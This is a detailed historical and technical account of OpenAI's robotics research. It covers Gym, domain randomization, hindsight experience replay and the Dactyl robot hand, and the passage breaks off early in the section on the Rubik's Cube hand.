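# OpenAI's robotics work from Dactyl to the November 2026 dissolution of its robotics team

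## Why OpenAI began with robots, and the methods it started from (2016–2017)

OpenAI has built two robotics teams and ended both. It stopped the first team's work in 2020 because robots produced training data slowly, while language models could learn from existing text. It broke up the second in November 2026, after one of its general-purpose models proved able to control robots without special robot training. 宋 (2026) gives these reasons in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, a history of both teams for the Chinese business site Huxiu, but cautions that pressure on OpenAI's finances may also have contributed to the second decision.

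### A household robot as a test problem

In June 2016, about six months after it was founded, OpenAI published a list of four technical goals by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk (OpenAI, 2016): a way to measure progress, a household robot, an agent that understands natural language, and a single agent that can play a wide variety of games. OpenAI intended to buy the robot rather than build it, and to have it do basic housework. A month later, Keay (2016) reported in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI is turning warehouse bots from Fetch Robotics* that the company was adapting warehouse robots for household chores. Most of the experiments that followed used a Fetch arm with a two-fingered gripper.

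OpenAI wanted each project, including the household robot, to produce general learning algorithms as well as a solution, and it called robotics "a good testbed" for many problems in AI. This was a sensible reason to work on robots, but a laboratory that uses them as a testbed has little reason to continue once it can learn more from another problem for the same money. Language was also on OpenAI's list of projects, though in 2016 it hardly looked easier than robotics, as OpenAI noted that there were no promising algorithms yet for carrying on a conversation.

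### Gym and Roboschool

OpenAI set out to train a *policy*, the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A policy is usually a neural network. Engineers write policies by hand for many factory robots, but OpenAI mostly used *reinforcement learning*, which means training a policy by trial and error with a numerical reward for success. The policy tries movements, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the ones that earn more reward more likely.

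The first thing OpenAI released for this purpose was Gym, a free toolkit of practice tasks that all share the same interface, in 2016. Gym supplies only the tasks, and users bring their own learning programs. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a loop in which the learning program sends an action to the task, and the task returns an observation, a reward and a signal that tells whether the attempt is over. Researchers had been testing their algorithms on slightly different versions of the same problem, and a small change in the reward can make a task far easier or harder. Gym therefore gave every task a version number, so that two results on the same version were comparable.

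Gym included simulated robots from the start, alongside Atari games and the board game Go. The robots ran on MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how bodies move and collide. Brockman and colleagues hoped eventually to connect the same interface to real robots. Gym's influence went well beyond robotics. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on the library's maintained successor, calls Gym the de facto standard for researchers who combine reinforcement learning with deep neural networks.

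MuJoCo required a paid license, and users complained, so in 2017 OpenAI released Roboschool, a set of twelve simulated robot tasks built on Bullet, a free physics engine. OpenAI acknowledged in the release that walking policies trained on Gym's earlier tasks tended to repeat one cycle of steps, and that a small push would often make the simulated robot fall over. In two of the new tasks, a simulated humanoid ran after a flag that kept changing place, and in the harder one the program also threw white cubes at the humanoid. The resulting walk was slower and less natural, but the humanoid could steer and recover from many situations. Most of OpenAI's early robotics work built on the observation that a policy copes with whatever varied during its training but can't be relied on to handle much else.

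### The reality gap and domain randomization

The main reason to train in a *simulator*, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings, is to save time. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect on a physical robot. Reinforcement learning also relies on random movements, which can be dangerous on real hardware. A simulator runs faster than real time and has no hardware to repair.

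A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real robot because of the *reality gap*, the difference between a simulator and the physical world. Real gears have play, real parts bend and wear, and simulated cameras produce poorer images than real ones. Engineers traditionally try to close the gap by measuring the robot and tuning the simulator to match. This is slow and error-prone, and tuning cannot add effects that the simulator does not model.

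*Domain randomization* varies a simulator's looks and physics widely during training, with the aim of making the real world amount to one more variation, rather than trying to make the simulator accurate. Tobin and colleagues tried it on the deliberately narrow problem of predicting the coordinates of a particular object on a table from one ordinary webcam picture.

To make a training example, the researchers' program put the object at a random spot on a simulated table, along with up to ten other shapes as distractions. It covered the objects, the table, the floor, the background and the robot with a random color, a gradient between two random colors, or a checker pattern. It varied the number, position and shine of the lights, moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimeters, tilted it slightly, and rendered the picture. The pictures looked nothing like a real laboratory. Because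 the program had placed the object, each picture came with the object's exact position, which someone would have to measure by hand for a real photograph. The researchers then trained an image-processing neural network to reduce the squared distance between its estimate and the true position, and tested it on real pictures with no further training.

On 480 real images of eight geometric shapes, the estimates were off by about 1.5 centimeters on average. The error on simulated images was three to five times smaller, at 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters, so a reality gap remained. Some cases were much worse than average. For a tetrahedron partly hidden behind another object, the error was 3.2 centimeters and varied widely from image to image.

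Tobin and colleagues also took the variations away one at a time, and the results are probably more useful than the headline number. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. Random noise in the images made almost no difference. With enough simulated pictures, a network that began from random values did nearly as well as one first trained on real photographs, although the researchers had expected that head start to be necessary.

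They then connected the detector to a Fetch robot, which picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter. It also picked out a can of Spam from other groceries, none of which had appeared in training, in 9 of 10 attempts. These are good results, but they measure only how well the system located objects. The researchers used two of their most reliable detectors and fixed the height of the table in advance, which reduced the problem to two dimensions. Off-the-shelf planning software moved the arm through a prescribed grasp, so the results did not depend on the simulator getting friction or weight right. Tobin and colleagues acknowledged that the general idea was not wholly new, since Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine had already flown a real quadrotor with a policy trained in varied simulated scenes. The new parts were the precision and the finding that the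 textures could be completely unrealistic.

In October 2017 OpenAI extended the method in two directions, one of which was to vary the shapes of objects. *Domain randomization and generative models for robotic grasping* (2017) describes training a network to plan grasps on millions of computer-generated objects that resemble nothing in particular. Comparable systems at the time often learned from hundreds or thousands of objects.

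OpenAI also randomized the physics of its simulations, which mattered more for its later work. The task was for a robot arm to push a hockey puck to a target on a table. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* reports 95 randomized properties, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction and damping of the puck, the height of the table, the delay between actions and the noise in the measurements.

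When colors are randomized, a network that looks for a cone can learn to ignore them, but a policy trained with randomized physics to push a puck cannot ignore friction, because a slippery puck needs a tap and a sticky one needs a long shove. A single snapshot of the table does not show how slippery the puck is, so a policy that reacts only to the present moment has to compromise between the two. OpenAI therefore used an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next. Once the arm has touched the puck, the policy can use the puck's movement to adjust the next push. OpenAI's networks without such memory failed at the task. The LSTM policy did about as well on the physical arm as in simulation, although it had never trained on the physical arm, and it tolerated significant calibration errors.

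Randomizing images teaches the network which visual differences to ignore, while randomizing physics can teach the policy to infer, during an attempt, the physical conditions it faces. The second result is more ambitious, but in 2017 the evidence for it came from experiments with one robot arm and one puck.

According to OpenAI, randomizing the simulator's physics made training three times slower, and learning from images instead of exact positions made it about five to ten times slower. The company saw three routes to a general-purpose robot: train on huge fleets of physical machines, make simulators more realistic, or randomize the simulators. It increasingly believed that randomization would matter most.

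### Learning from a failed push

Randomization helps a policy survive the move to a real robot, but the policy has to work first, and training one for ordinary handling tasks proved surprisingly hard because of the reward. Walking is easy to score, since every centimeter forward can earn a little more. For lifting a box to a chosen point in the air, the natural reward is all or nothing, and an arm that starts with random movements will almost never earn it. Every attempt then gets the same score, so the algorithm has no information about which movements work better.

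The usual solution is to reward partial progress. For stacking blocks, OpenAI explained, a programmer would have to reward the hand for being near the block, approaching it at the right angle, lifting it, bringing it closer to its destination, and so on, then balance these rewards against each other. OpenAI reported that it spent months trying and failing to get standard algorithms to pick up and place objects.

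*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to keep the all-or-nothing reward. After a failed attempt, the algorithm treats the place where the object ended up as if it had been the target.

In an invented example, the target is 25 centimeters to the right of a box. The reward is 0 when the box is within 7 centimeters of the target (the margin Andrychowicz and colleagues used to judge pushes) and −1 otherwise. In three movements, the arm misses the box, nudges it, and then pushes it farther but still not far enough.

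| Movement | Box position afterwards | Reward with the target at 25 cm | Reward with the target relabelled as 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

The algorithm stores the attempt twice, once with the real target and once with the relabelled one. The second record is still accurate, because the target influenced which movements the arm made but not how the box responded to them. The same three movements are therefore an example of how to get a box to 12 centimeters. The method requires a training algorithm that can learn from movements chosen for some other purpose (an "off-policy" algorithm) and a policy that takes the target as one of its inputs. Given both, the network can draw on many such accidental successes at different places when it has to reach a target it has never hit.

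Alongside the policy, the algorithm used here trains a second network to estimate the sum of all future rewards after a given movement, with each step into the future counting 0.98 times as much as the one before. If the arm never succeeds, every reward is −1 and the sum is −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50 for every movement, so the policy has no way to tell which movements are better. A single 0 in a relabelled record creates a difference between them. Early in training, the relabelled targets are close by because the arm barely moves the box. They spread out as the arm improves, so training progresses from easy targets to hard ones on its own.

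Andrychowicz and colleagues first showed the effect on a toy puzzle in which a program flips switches one at a time until they match a random pattern. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 switches, which have about 8,000 possible patterns. With relabelling, it solved the puzzle for 50 switches, which have more than a quadrillion possible patterns.

They then moved to a simulated Fetch arm and three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. The same algorithm solved none of these without relabelling, but with it the arm learned all three almost perfectly, at least when the substitute targets were places the object reached later in the same attempt. To help the arm learn to pick up the box, the researchers at first started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later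 found that they could skip this if some of the targets lay on the table.

On the same tasks, rewarding partial progress worked worse than rewarding only success. With the simple distance-based rewards the researchers tried, the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Sometimes it learned not to touch the box, presumably because a clumsy touch usually lowered its score. Andrychowicz and colleagues conceded that a more carefully designed reward might well have worked, but they were trying to avoid the work of designing one.

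In a very small test on a real robot, the policy for picking up a box succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact positions from the simulator, but on the real robot a separate network estimated the box's position from camera images, with small errors. The researchers again used randomization, retraining the policy with random errors of about a centimeter added to its measurements, and it then succeeded in 5 of 5 trials. Their explanation for the earlier failures is convincing, but five trials are too few to establish the success rate, since a policy that works only 55 percent of the time would still succeed in all five about once in twenty tries.

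### Showing instead of rewarding

*Imitation learning* needs no rewards, because it trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. These often come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records what the robot senses and how it moves. The weakness in 2017 was that each new task required new demonstrations and another round of training.

In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) wanted a network to perform a new task after seeing a single demonstration. They trained it on pairs of demonstrations of the same task, such as building the same towers from blocks that started in different places. The network received all of the first demonstration and one moment from the second, and had to predict the movement made at that moment. To do this well across 140 arrangements of blocks, it had to work out from the first demonstration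 which block went on which. The researchers then tested it on 43 new arrangements. It succeeded almost every time when the towers took few steps to build, and less often as the number of steps grew.

OpenAI's *Robots that learn* (2017) shows the method on a physical robot. A person stacks virtual blocks once, in virtual reality, and the robot builds the same towers from real blocks that start in different positions. A vision network trained by domain randomization locates the blocks. A second network takes the plan from the person's demonstration, but it learned how to move blocks from 1,000 training examples per arrangement, generated by a hand-written program. OpenAI also had to add random errors to the program's movements, because otherwise the examples contained no recoveries from mistakes and the trained network usually failed to finish its towers.

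Duan and colleagues gave the robot its instructions by demonstration because, they explained, language processing was not yet good enough to describe a complex task to a robot in words. The later *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in words as input and outputs robot movements. Developers train such models on robot data, so they again need large numbers of recorded demonstrations.

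### Few joints, little contact

In nearly all of this work, the robot needed to make only simple movements. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the gripper at a fixed angle and let the policy control four numbers, three for the gripper's position and one for the opening between its fingers. A push or a grasp involves one or two points of contact, and a small error in the simulated friction does limited harm. Tobin and colleagues had left "contact-rich manipulation" to future work.

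A hand with several jointed fingers leaves much less room for error. As it turns an object, its fingers constantly make and break contact, each contact depends on friction that the simulator only approximates, and one bad movement can drop the object for good. The policy also has many more joints to coordinate, so random movements are even less likely to achieve anything useful. OpenAI was already preparing for these difficulties in February 2018, when it released eight simulated tasks from its own research. *Ingredients for robotics research* describes them as significantly more difficult than Gym's earlier robot tasks, which recent algorithms could by then solve easily. Four used the Fetch arm, and four used the Shadow Hand, a robot hand modeled on the human one. OpenAI used the same hand in its next project, Dactyl. According to *Learning dexterity*, that project aimed to find out whether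 domain randomization, scaled up, could solve a task well beyond the reach of existing methods in robotics.

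## Dactyl: a robot hand learns to turn a block (2018)

On July 30, 2018, OpenAI presented Dactyl, a system that made a five-fingered robot hand turn a block in its palm to any orientation a program specified. The policy controlling the hand was trained only in simulation. The real hand typically managed 13 rotations in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. In its best trial it reached 50, where the researchers stopped counting. With a policy trained without domain randomization, it typically managed none. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the system and the trials.

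### The task and the hand

Roboticists call this skill *in-hand manipulation*, which means moving an object within one hand by using the fingers. At the start of a trial, the block lay on the upturned palm, and a program picked a target orientation at random. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the program picked another. The trial ended when the block fell, when 80 seconds passed without a success, or after 50 successes. That margin is generous, and OpenAI used only targets in which a flat face pointed up. When Handa, Allshire and colleagues took up the same task at the chip company NVIDIA in *DeXtreme* (2022), they dropped the flat-face restriction.

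The Shadow Dexterous Hand had been on sale since 2005, but few laboratories used it because it was hard to control. It has 24 joints, compared with 7 for a typical robot arm. Sixteen move independently, and the other eight, in the outer parts of the four fingers, move in linked pairs. Each of the 20 motors in the hand's base pulls on two tendons, one for each direction.

Earlier programs for such hands usually computed a plan from exact models of the hand and the object, and failed when the models were slightly wrong. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning, but some worked only in simulation, and others trained on a physical hand, which allowed too few attempts to learn anything but very simple policies. According to OpenAI, researchers had no widely accepted way to model contact between objects.

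The hand stood in a cage with 16 motion-capture cameras, which located blinking markers on the fingertips to within about 20 micrometers. OpenAI tracked the block in two ways. In one setup, the block carried markers too. In the other, three ordinary color cameras filmed it and a neural network estimated its position and orientation. Both setups relied on the fingertip markers, so even the one with ordinary cameras needed the motion-capture cage.

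The hand also had touch sensors in its fingertips, but OpenAI did not use them. Each sensor measures the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon, which depends not only on the force on the fingertip but also on the temperature, the air pressure and the shape of the contact. A simulator can easily compute whether a finger touches the block, but it can't easily reproduce the sensor's readings. The researchers withheld the hand's joint-angle readings from the policy for a similar reason. They generally got better results from a few measurements they could simulate well than from many they couldn't.

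### A simulator tuned to the hand, then varied

The policy trained on a simulated copy of the hand in the MuJoCo physics engine. MuJoCo treats bodies as rigid, so the simulated fingertips did not deform like the real rubber ones. The simulated motors also turned the joints directly, while the real motors pulled on tendons that stretch.

OpenAI began to close the reality gap in the traditional way. The researchers recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and adjusted 264 parameters, such as the damping and friction of each joint, to match the simulated movements to the real ones as closely as possible. Then they varied the simulation around those values.

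| Property | Variation during training |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95 to 105 percent of the default |
| Mass of the object and of the hand's parts | 50 to 150 percent |
| Surface friction | 70 to 130 percent |
| Damping of the joints | 30 to 300 percent |
| Force with which the motors respond | 75 to 150 percent |
| Gravity | random shift along each axis, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² |
| Delay | each motor has a 50 percent chance of acting one step (about 80 milliseconds) late |
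| Measured fingertip positions | random errors of about 1 mm that last the whole attempt, plus about 2 mm that change at every step |
| Lost fingertip markers | readings freeze for a second, with a probability of 0.2 per second |
| Pushes on the object | small random forces, in 0.1 to 10 percent of steps |
| Camera positions | within 1.5 mm of the measured ones |
| Color of the hand | any |

A sideways shift in gravity is equivalent to mounting the hand at a slightly different angle, and 0.4 m/s² amounts to about 2 degrees. Some other entries stand in for effects that MuJoCo doesn't model. The researchers also added a simple model of slack in the tendons. When a motor reverses direction, it has to take up the slack before the joint moves.

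OpenAI announced Dactyl as proof that a policy trained in simulation can solve a real task "without physically-accurate modeling of the world". The simulation did not model the contacts or the rubber accurately, but OpenAI's description understates the role of calibration. Andrychowicz and colleagues found it important to center the randomization ranges on realistic values. In an earlier experiment with a robot arm and a puck, described in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues had done little calibration and had varied the puck's friction by a factor of 50 and the arm's joint damping by a factor of 100. For Dactyl's harder task, OpenAI relied more on measurement and varied the physics less, with friction changing by less than a factor of two.

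### The reward

At each step, the policy earned one point for every radian by which the angle between the block and its target shrank. It lost points at the same rate if the angle grew, so rocking the block back and forth gained nothing. The policy earned 5 more points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. For a target a quarter turn (1.57 radians) away, turning the block earned about 1.2 points, so most of the reward came from reaching the target.

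OpenAI had found in 2017 that such rewards for partial progress worked badly when a robot arm had to push or lift a box. They probably work better for turning a block in the palm, because the block is already touching the hand and even random finger movements will turn it a little.

Each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.998. At 80 milliseconds a step, a reward 28 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one. Dropping the block therefore reduced the total reward by much more than 20 points, because it also ended any chance of reward from later targets.

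### Why memory helps

Every 80 milliseconds, the policy received 22 numbers: the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block, and the remaining rotation between the block and its target orientation. The researchers accidentally left out the block's current orientation, but this made little difference. The policy then chose one of 11 changes in angle for each of the 20 motors, ranging from a large movement in one direction to a large movement in the other.

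The 22 numbers the policy receives don't include the block's weight or the amount of slack in a tendon, so OpenAI again used an LSTM, the type of network with memory it had used to push the puck. If the index finger is slack, the fingertip moves less than it should when the policy commands a bend. A network without memory can't connect the two events, so it will command the same bend whenever the same position recurs, and can keep doing so until time runs out. An LSTM can keep a trace of the mismatch in its internal state and command a larger bend the next time.

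Training produces this behavior because the simulator sampled properties such as friction and mass at the start of each attempt and kept them fixed until the end. A finger that was slack in the first second was still slack in the tenth, so a policy that used early clues dropped the block less often and earned more reward. Training did not specify which clues to use. On the real hand, the network's weights stay fixed, but its internal state adapts to the hand's physics as it did to the physics of each simulated hand. OpenAI later described this in a set of slides as meta-learning, or learning how to learn, produced by combining varied environments with memory.

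There is direct evidence that the memory held such information. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the LSTM's internal state, in 80 percent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy with memory averaged 18.8 rotations, while the one without averaged 4.7 and often got stuck. Both kinds of network learned equally fast and equally well in a simulator without randomization, so the LSTM did not do better simply because it was a more powerful network. But memory also helps to smooth out noisy measurements and bridge missing ones, both common in the randomized simulator, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from adapting to the physics.

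Peng and colleagues had compared networks with and without memory on the puck, and the difference was smaller than OpenAI's announcement of that work suggested. The arm succeeded in 89 percent of 28 real trials with memory and in 67 percent of 12 trials without it. With memory, it did just as well when the researchers attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) supports the explanation with a two-legged walking robot. The memory also encoded that robot's physical properties, and policies with memory transferred reliably to the real machine only if their training had included randomized physics.

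### Proximal Policy Optimization

OpenAI trained the policy with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). During training, the policy assigns a probability to each possible movement and randomly picks one according to those probabilities. PPO collects a batch of attempts, raises the probability of movements that turned out better than expected, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats the process with a new batch.

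The difficulty is how far to go with each batch. The data show what happened when the old policy was in control. If the algorithm changes the probabilities too much, the new policy will get into situations about which the batch contains no information, and its performance may collapse. PPO limits the change with a formula. Let *r* be the new probability of a movement divided by its old probability, and let *A*, the *advantage*, be the amount by which the result was better or worse than expected. For each recorded movement, the algorithm tries to increase

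min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A* )

where "clip" replaces any value of *r* outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range.

Suppose the old policy chose a certain bend of the thumb 10 percent of the time, and the bend worked well. Making it more likely increases the formula's value until the bend's probability reaches 12 percent, after which further increases add nothing for this batch. If the bend worked badly, making it less likely increases the value until the probability falls to 8 percent. Taking the minimum ensures that changes in the wrong direction are not clipped. If adjustments for other movements lower the good bend's probability to 5 percent, the formula counts the full loss.

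Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random movement got 0 and the best result got 1. With the limits used here, PPO averaged 0.82. Without any limit it averaged −0.39, worse than random, because training failed badly on one task. PPO remained in use well beyond robotics, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still discusses it as background for a new way of training language models.

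PPO gets its expectations from a *value network*, a second network that estimates future rewards, as in the hindsight-replay experiments. This network is needed only during training, so it can use information that no real robot could supply. Dactyl's policy received 22 numbers with simulated measurement errors, while the value network received 85 without errors, including the angle and speed of every joint and how fast the block was moving and turning. The extra measurements made the value network's estimates easier to learn, and the policy never came to depend on them. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) had already used this arrangement for policies that work from camera images.

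### A hundred years of practice

PPO learns only from movements made under its current policy or a very recent version of it. It can't keep reusing old attempts as hindsight replay does, so it needs a great deal of new experience. OpenAI generated this experience with Rapid, the training system it had built for OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. For Dactyl, 384 machines with 16 processor cores each ran the simulated hands, and one machine with 8 graphics processors updated the networks.

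Together they generated about two years of experience per hour. Each core ran at only about three times real speed, so the gain came almost entirely from running thousands of simulations at once. Training took about 50 hours, or a hundred simulated years. OpenAI paid Google $3,500 for the computing, according to Nakashima's Associated Press report *A robotic hand can juggle a cube—with lots of training* (2018). The larger cost was labor, since a team of researchers had worked on the hand for about a year.

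The policy needed more than thirty times as much simulated experience to reach the same level with randomized physics as without it, a far greater slowdown than for the puck. Without randomization, it needed about three simulated years, which took about an hour and a half. More machines could make up for this slowdown, within limits, and doubling the hardware again made training about 1.8 times faster.

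### Finding the block with cameras

OpenAI trained the vision network separately. The researchers ran the finished policy in the simulator to collect a million situations, and rendered them with Unity, a game engine that produces more varied images than MuJoCo. The network received three small images of the same moment from different sides, because the block's orientation can be ambiguous from a single camera and the fingers often hide part of the block.

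In its 2017 experiments with objects on a table, OpenAI gave everything random colors. For Dactyl, it let the hand be any color but kept the block's colors close to the real ones, varying the hue by only 1 percent. This was probably because the network could tell the six faces apart only by how they looked.

On new images from Unity, the estimates were off by 2.7 degrees and 3.1 millimeters on average. On 992 sets of real images, they were off by 5.0 degrees and 9.3 millimeters, though some of this came from errors in the motion-capture measurements used as the reference. The researchers had also tried adding real images to the training set, but these stopped making a difference as the simulated images improved, and the final network was trained without them.

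The setup was still delicate. A white background helped, and so did wiping the block between trials to remove dirt left by the hand. Handa and colleagues point out that OpenAI's network depended on one fixed arrangement of cameras.

### Trials on the real hand

The researchers ran 100 trials of each policy in simulation and 10 on the real hand, and counted consecutive successful rotations up to a limit of 50.

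| Object and tracking method | Simulation: mean | Simulation: median | Real hand: mean | Real hand: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, motion capture | 43.4 | 50 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Block, motion capture, wrist joint locked | 44.2 | 50 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Block, cameras | 30.0 | 33 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Octagonal prism, motion capture | 29.0 | 30 | 7.8 | 5 |

The gap between simulation and reality had narrowed but was still large. At least half of the block trials with motion capture reached the limit in simulation, compared with one in ten on the real hand.

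The ten real trials in the first row ended after 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 rotations. This spread is roughly what chance would produce if every rotation had the same small risk of failure. The hand completed 188 rotations and failed nine times, a success rate of about 95 percent per rotation. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself* (2018) reported that the hand had succeeded "13 out of 50 times", which misreads the median of 13 rotations per trial as a success rate and makes the policy seem much worse than it was.

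The success rate was about 94 percent when cameras replaced the markers on the block. Andrychowicz and colleagues called the difference from the marker trials surprisingly small. Ten trials of each kind are too few to show whether the two methods differed, but they rule out a collapse in performance, which was the main risk with a vision network trained only on artificial images.

In the most informative trials, the researchers tested policies trained with parts of the randomization switched off. They tested the five policies that used motion capture during the same period and alternated between them, in case the hand's condition changed.

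| Training environment | Mean | Median | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| No measurement errors | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| No variation in physics | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
| No added effects (delay, slack, lost markers, pushes) | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

The policy trained without randomization failed on about half of the rotations it attempted. It had mastered the simulated hand, so the failures came from the move to the real one. Varying the simulated physics was not enough to prevent them, and the policy also had to practice with defects that OpenAI added manually, such as motor delays and lost tracking markers. Choosing those defects required knowledge of the real system.

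Practice with measurement errors mattered little with motion capture, which is very precise, but leaving it out with cameras cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. The researchers trained only one policy in each environment, so some of the smaller differences may be due to luck in training, though the difference between full randomization and none is too large for that.

### Grasps, other objects and breakages

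OpenAI trained the policy without human demonstrations, and the reward did not favor any particular grip. The policy still learned many of the grips that people use, including a two-fingertip pinch, a three-finger grip and a whole-hand grip. It also learned to let the block pivot between two fingers, move its fingers one after another to new positions, and use gravity to help turn the block.

In precise grips, people mostly use the thumb with the index or middle finger, but the policy tended to use the little finger instead. This is probably because the Shadow Hand's little finger has one more joint movement than its index, middle and ring fingers. The difference from people suggests that the grips came from the mechanics of hands and blocks rather than from anything human in the training.

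OpenAI also trained the block policy further on an eight-sided prism, without changing the randomization. Its announcement describes the result as high performance. That overstates a median of five rotations, but the result does show that the ranges chosen for the block were of some use for another object. With a ball, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. The researchers suspected that this was because they had not randomized any of the properties that govern rolling. Each shape needed its own training, and the researchers left training a single policy for several objects to future work.

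The hand most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist downward. The joint that makes this movement also broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. Locking it gave the best results, with a median of 28.5, and the policy's movements became more deliberate. The hand sometimes dropped the block within seconds of starting, perhaps because the policy had wrongly estimated some property of the hand or the block. At other times the edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have.

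Breakages were among the project's main difficulties. Every repair took time and could change how the hand behaved, so the researchers had to collect the results in the first table at different times, which makes the comparison between the locked and unlocked wrist less certain. Software caused trouble too. One engineer consistently got better results than everyone else with the same policy, and the team eventually traced the difference to a timing bug that his faster laptop masked.

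### How other researchers judged it

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was working on similar methods, told Nakashima that the achievement was a big deal because it showed how much progress is possible in simulation when physical experiments are so hard. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* later reported that Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had said she would not have imagined it could work.

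The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks told MIT Technology Review that the hand would not fit into an industrial workflow any time soon, but he did not consider that a fault. The hand lay palm up, so gravity helped keep the block in place. It did not have to pick up the block or use it for a task, and a failure rate of one in twenty would be far too high for a factory.

OpenAI put more weight on the claim that its methods were general, since the same algorithm and training code had learned both Dota 2 and the block. Axios' *A robot hand is a breakthrough for more capable AI* (2018) quotes Blake Richards of the University of Toronto, who concluded that useful real-world AI should be possible with "only a few small tweaks" to existing systems. That is hard to reconcile with the year of work a team of researchers put in. The team could reuse the training code, but the simulated hand, the calibration,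 the choice of sensors and the list of things to randomize were all specific to this robot. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told MIT Technology Review that it takes a lot of human effort to find the right network for a specific task.

Other laboratories found the result hard to reproduce, which Handa and colleagues attribute partly to the complexity of OpenAI's training setup. Their version, four years later, used three ordinary cameras, no markers, eight graphics processors, and a four-fingered hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. It averaged 10 to 15 rotations, depending on the day, when the randomization ranges were set manually, as in Dactyl, and 21 to 28 when the ranges widened automatically during training, a method OpenAI introduced in 2019. These results show that the approach works outside OpenAI and on another hand. The figures are not strictly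 comparable with OpenAI's, because the hand and the simulator were different and the trials did not stop at 50. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for example in *EigenDEXplore* (2026).

Alex Ray, one of the engineers who built Dactyl, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had no plans to commercialize it. Ray expected more computing power and more randomization to improve the hand, and did not think the team had reached the limit of either.

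## The Rubik's Cube hand and the dispute over what it had learned (2019)

On October 15, 2019, OpenAI announced that the hand from the block experiments could solve a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program computed which faces to turn, and a policy that had again trained only in simulation moved the fingers. In ten trials, the best policy completed a full scramble twice and at least half of it six times. Within days, researchers were publicly arguing about whether OpenAI had presented the result fairly. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) had disclosed most of the disputed facts, but some were hard to find in the company's announcement or missing from it.

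The cube had been the goal from the start. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the project began in May 2017, and a simulated hand solved the cube that July. A year later, the real hand could still only turn a block, so most of the work went into getting from simulation to the physical hand. In a blog post about the result, Irpan (2019) remarked that robot hardware is generally terrible to work with.

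### Turns, flips and jammed faces

The hand needed only two kinds of movement. A *rotation* turns the top face of the cube by 90 degrees, and a *flip* turns the whole cube so that another face is on top. The researchers found the top face far easier to turn than the others, so the hand always brought the face it needed to turn to the top first. The Kociemba solver, which was existing software, produced the sequence of steps, and the policy received them one at a time as targets.

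A block is a single rigid object, and a slight tilt does little harm. A Rubik's Cube has 26 small pieces that press against one another, and a partly turned face locks the faces next to it. Real cubes tolerate a small misalignment because the face tends to snap back into place, but the tolerance varies between cube models. During training, the faces counted as aligned only when all six were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of straight, a quarter of the margin that had been allowed for the block's orientation.

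The simulated cube had 66 *degrees of freedom*, meaning independent ways its parts could move. It jammed too easily with sharp-edged pieces, so the researchers beveled the edges by about 1.4 millimeters. They made only a rough attempt to match its friction and stiffness to those of a real cube.

The researchers put more work into simulating the hand. In the 2018 simulation, the two linked joints at the end of each finger bent by roughly the same amount, whereas on the real hand the nearer joint bends first. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this and recalibrated the joints. On a simplified cube with only two movable faces, a policy trained in the old simulation averaged 4.8 rotations in ten trials on the real hand, and a policy trained in the new one averaged 14.3. OpenAI's new training method reduced the need for an accurate model, but this experiment shows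 that accuracy still helped, despite the company's statement that the method "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world".

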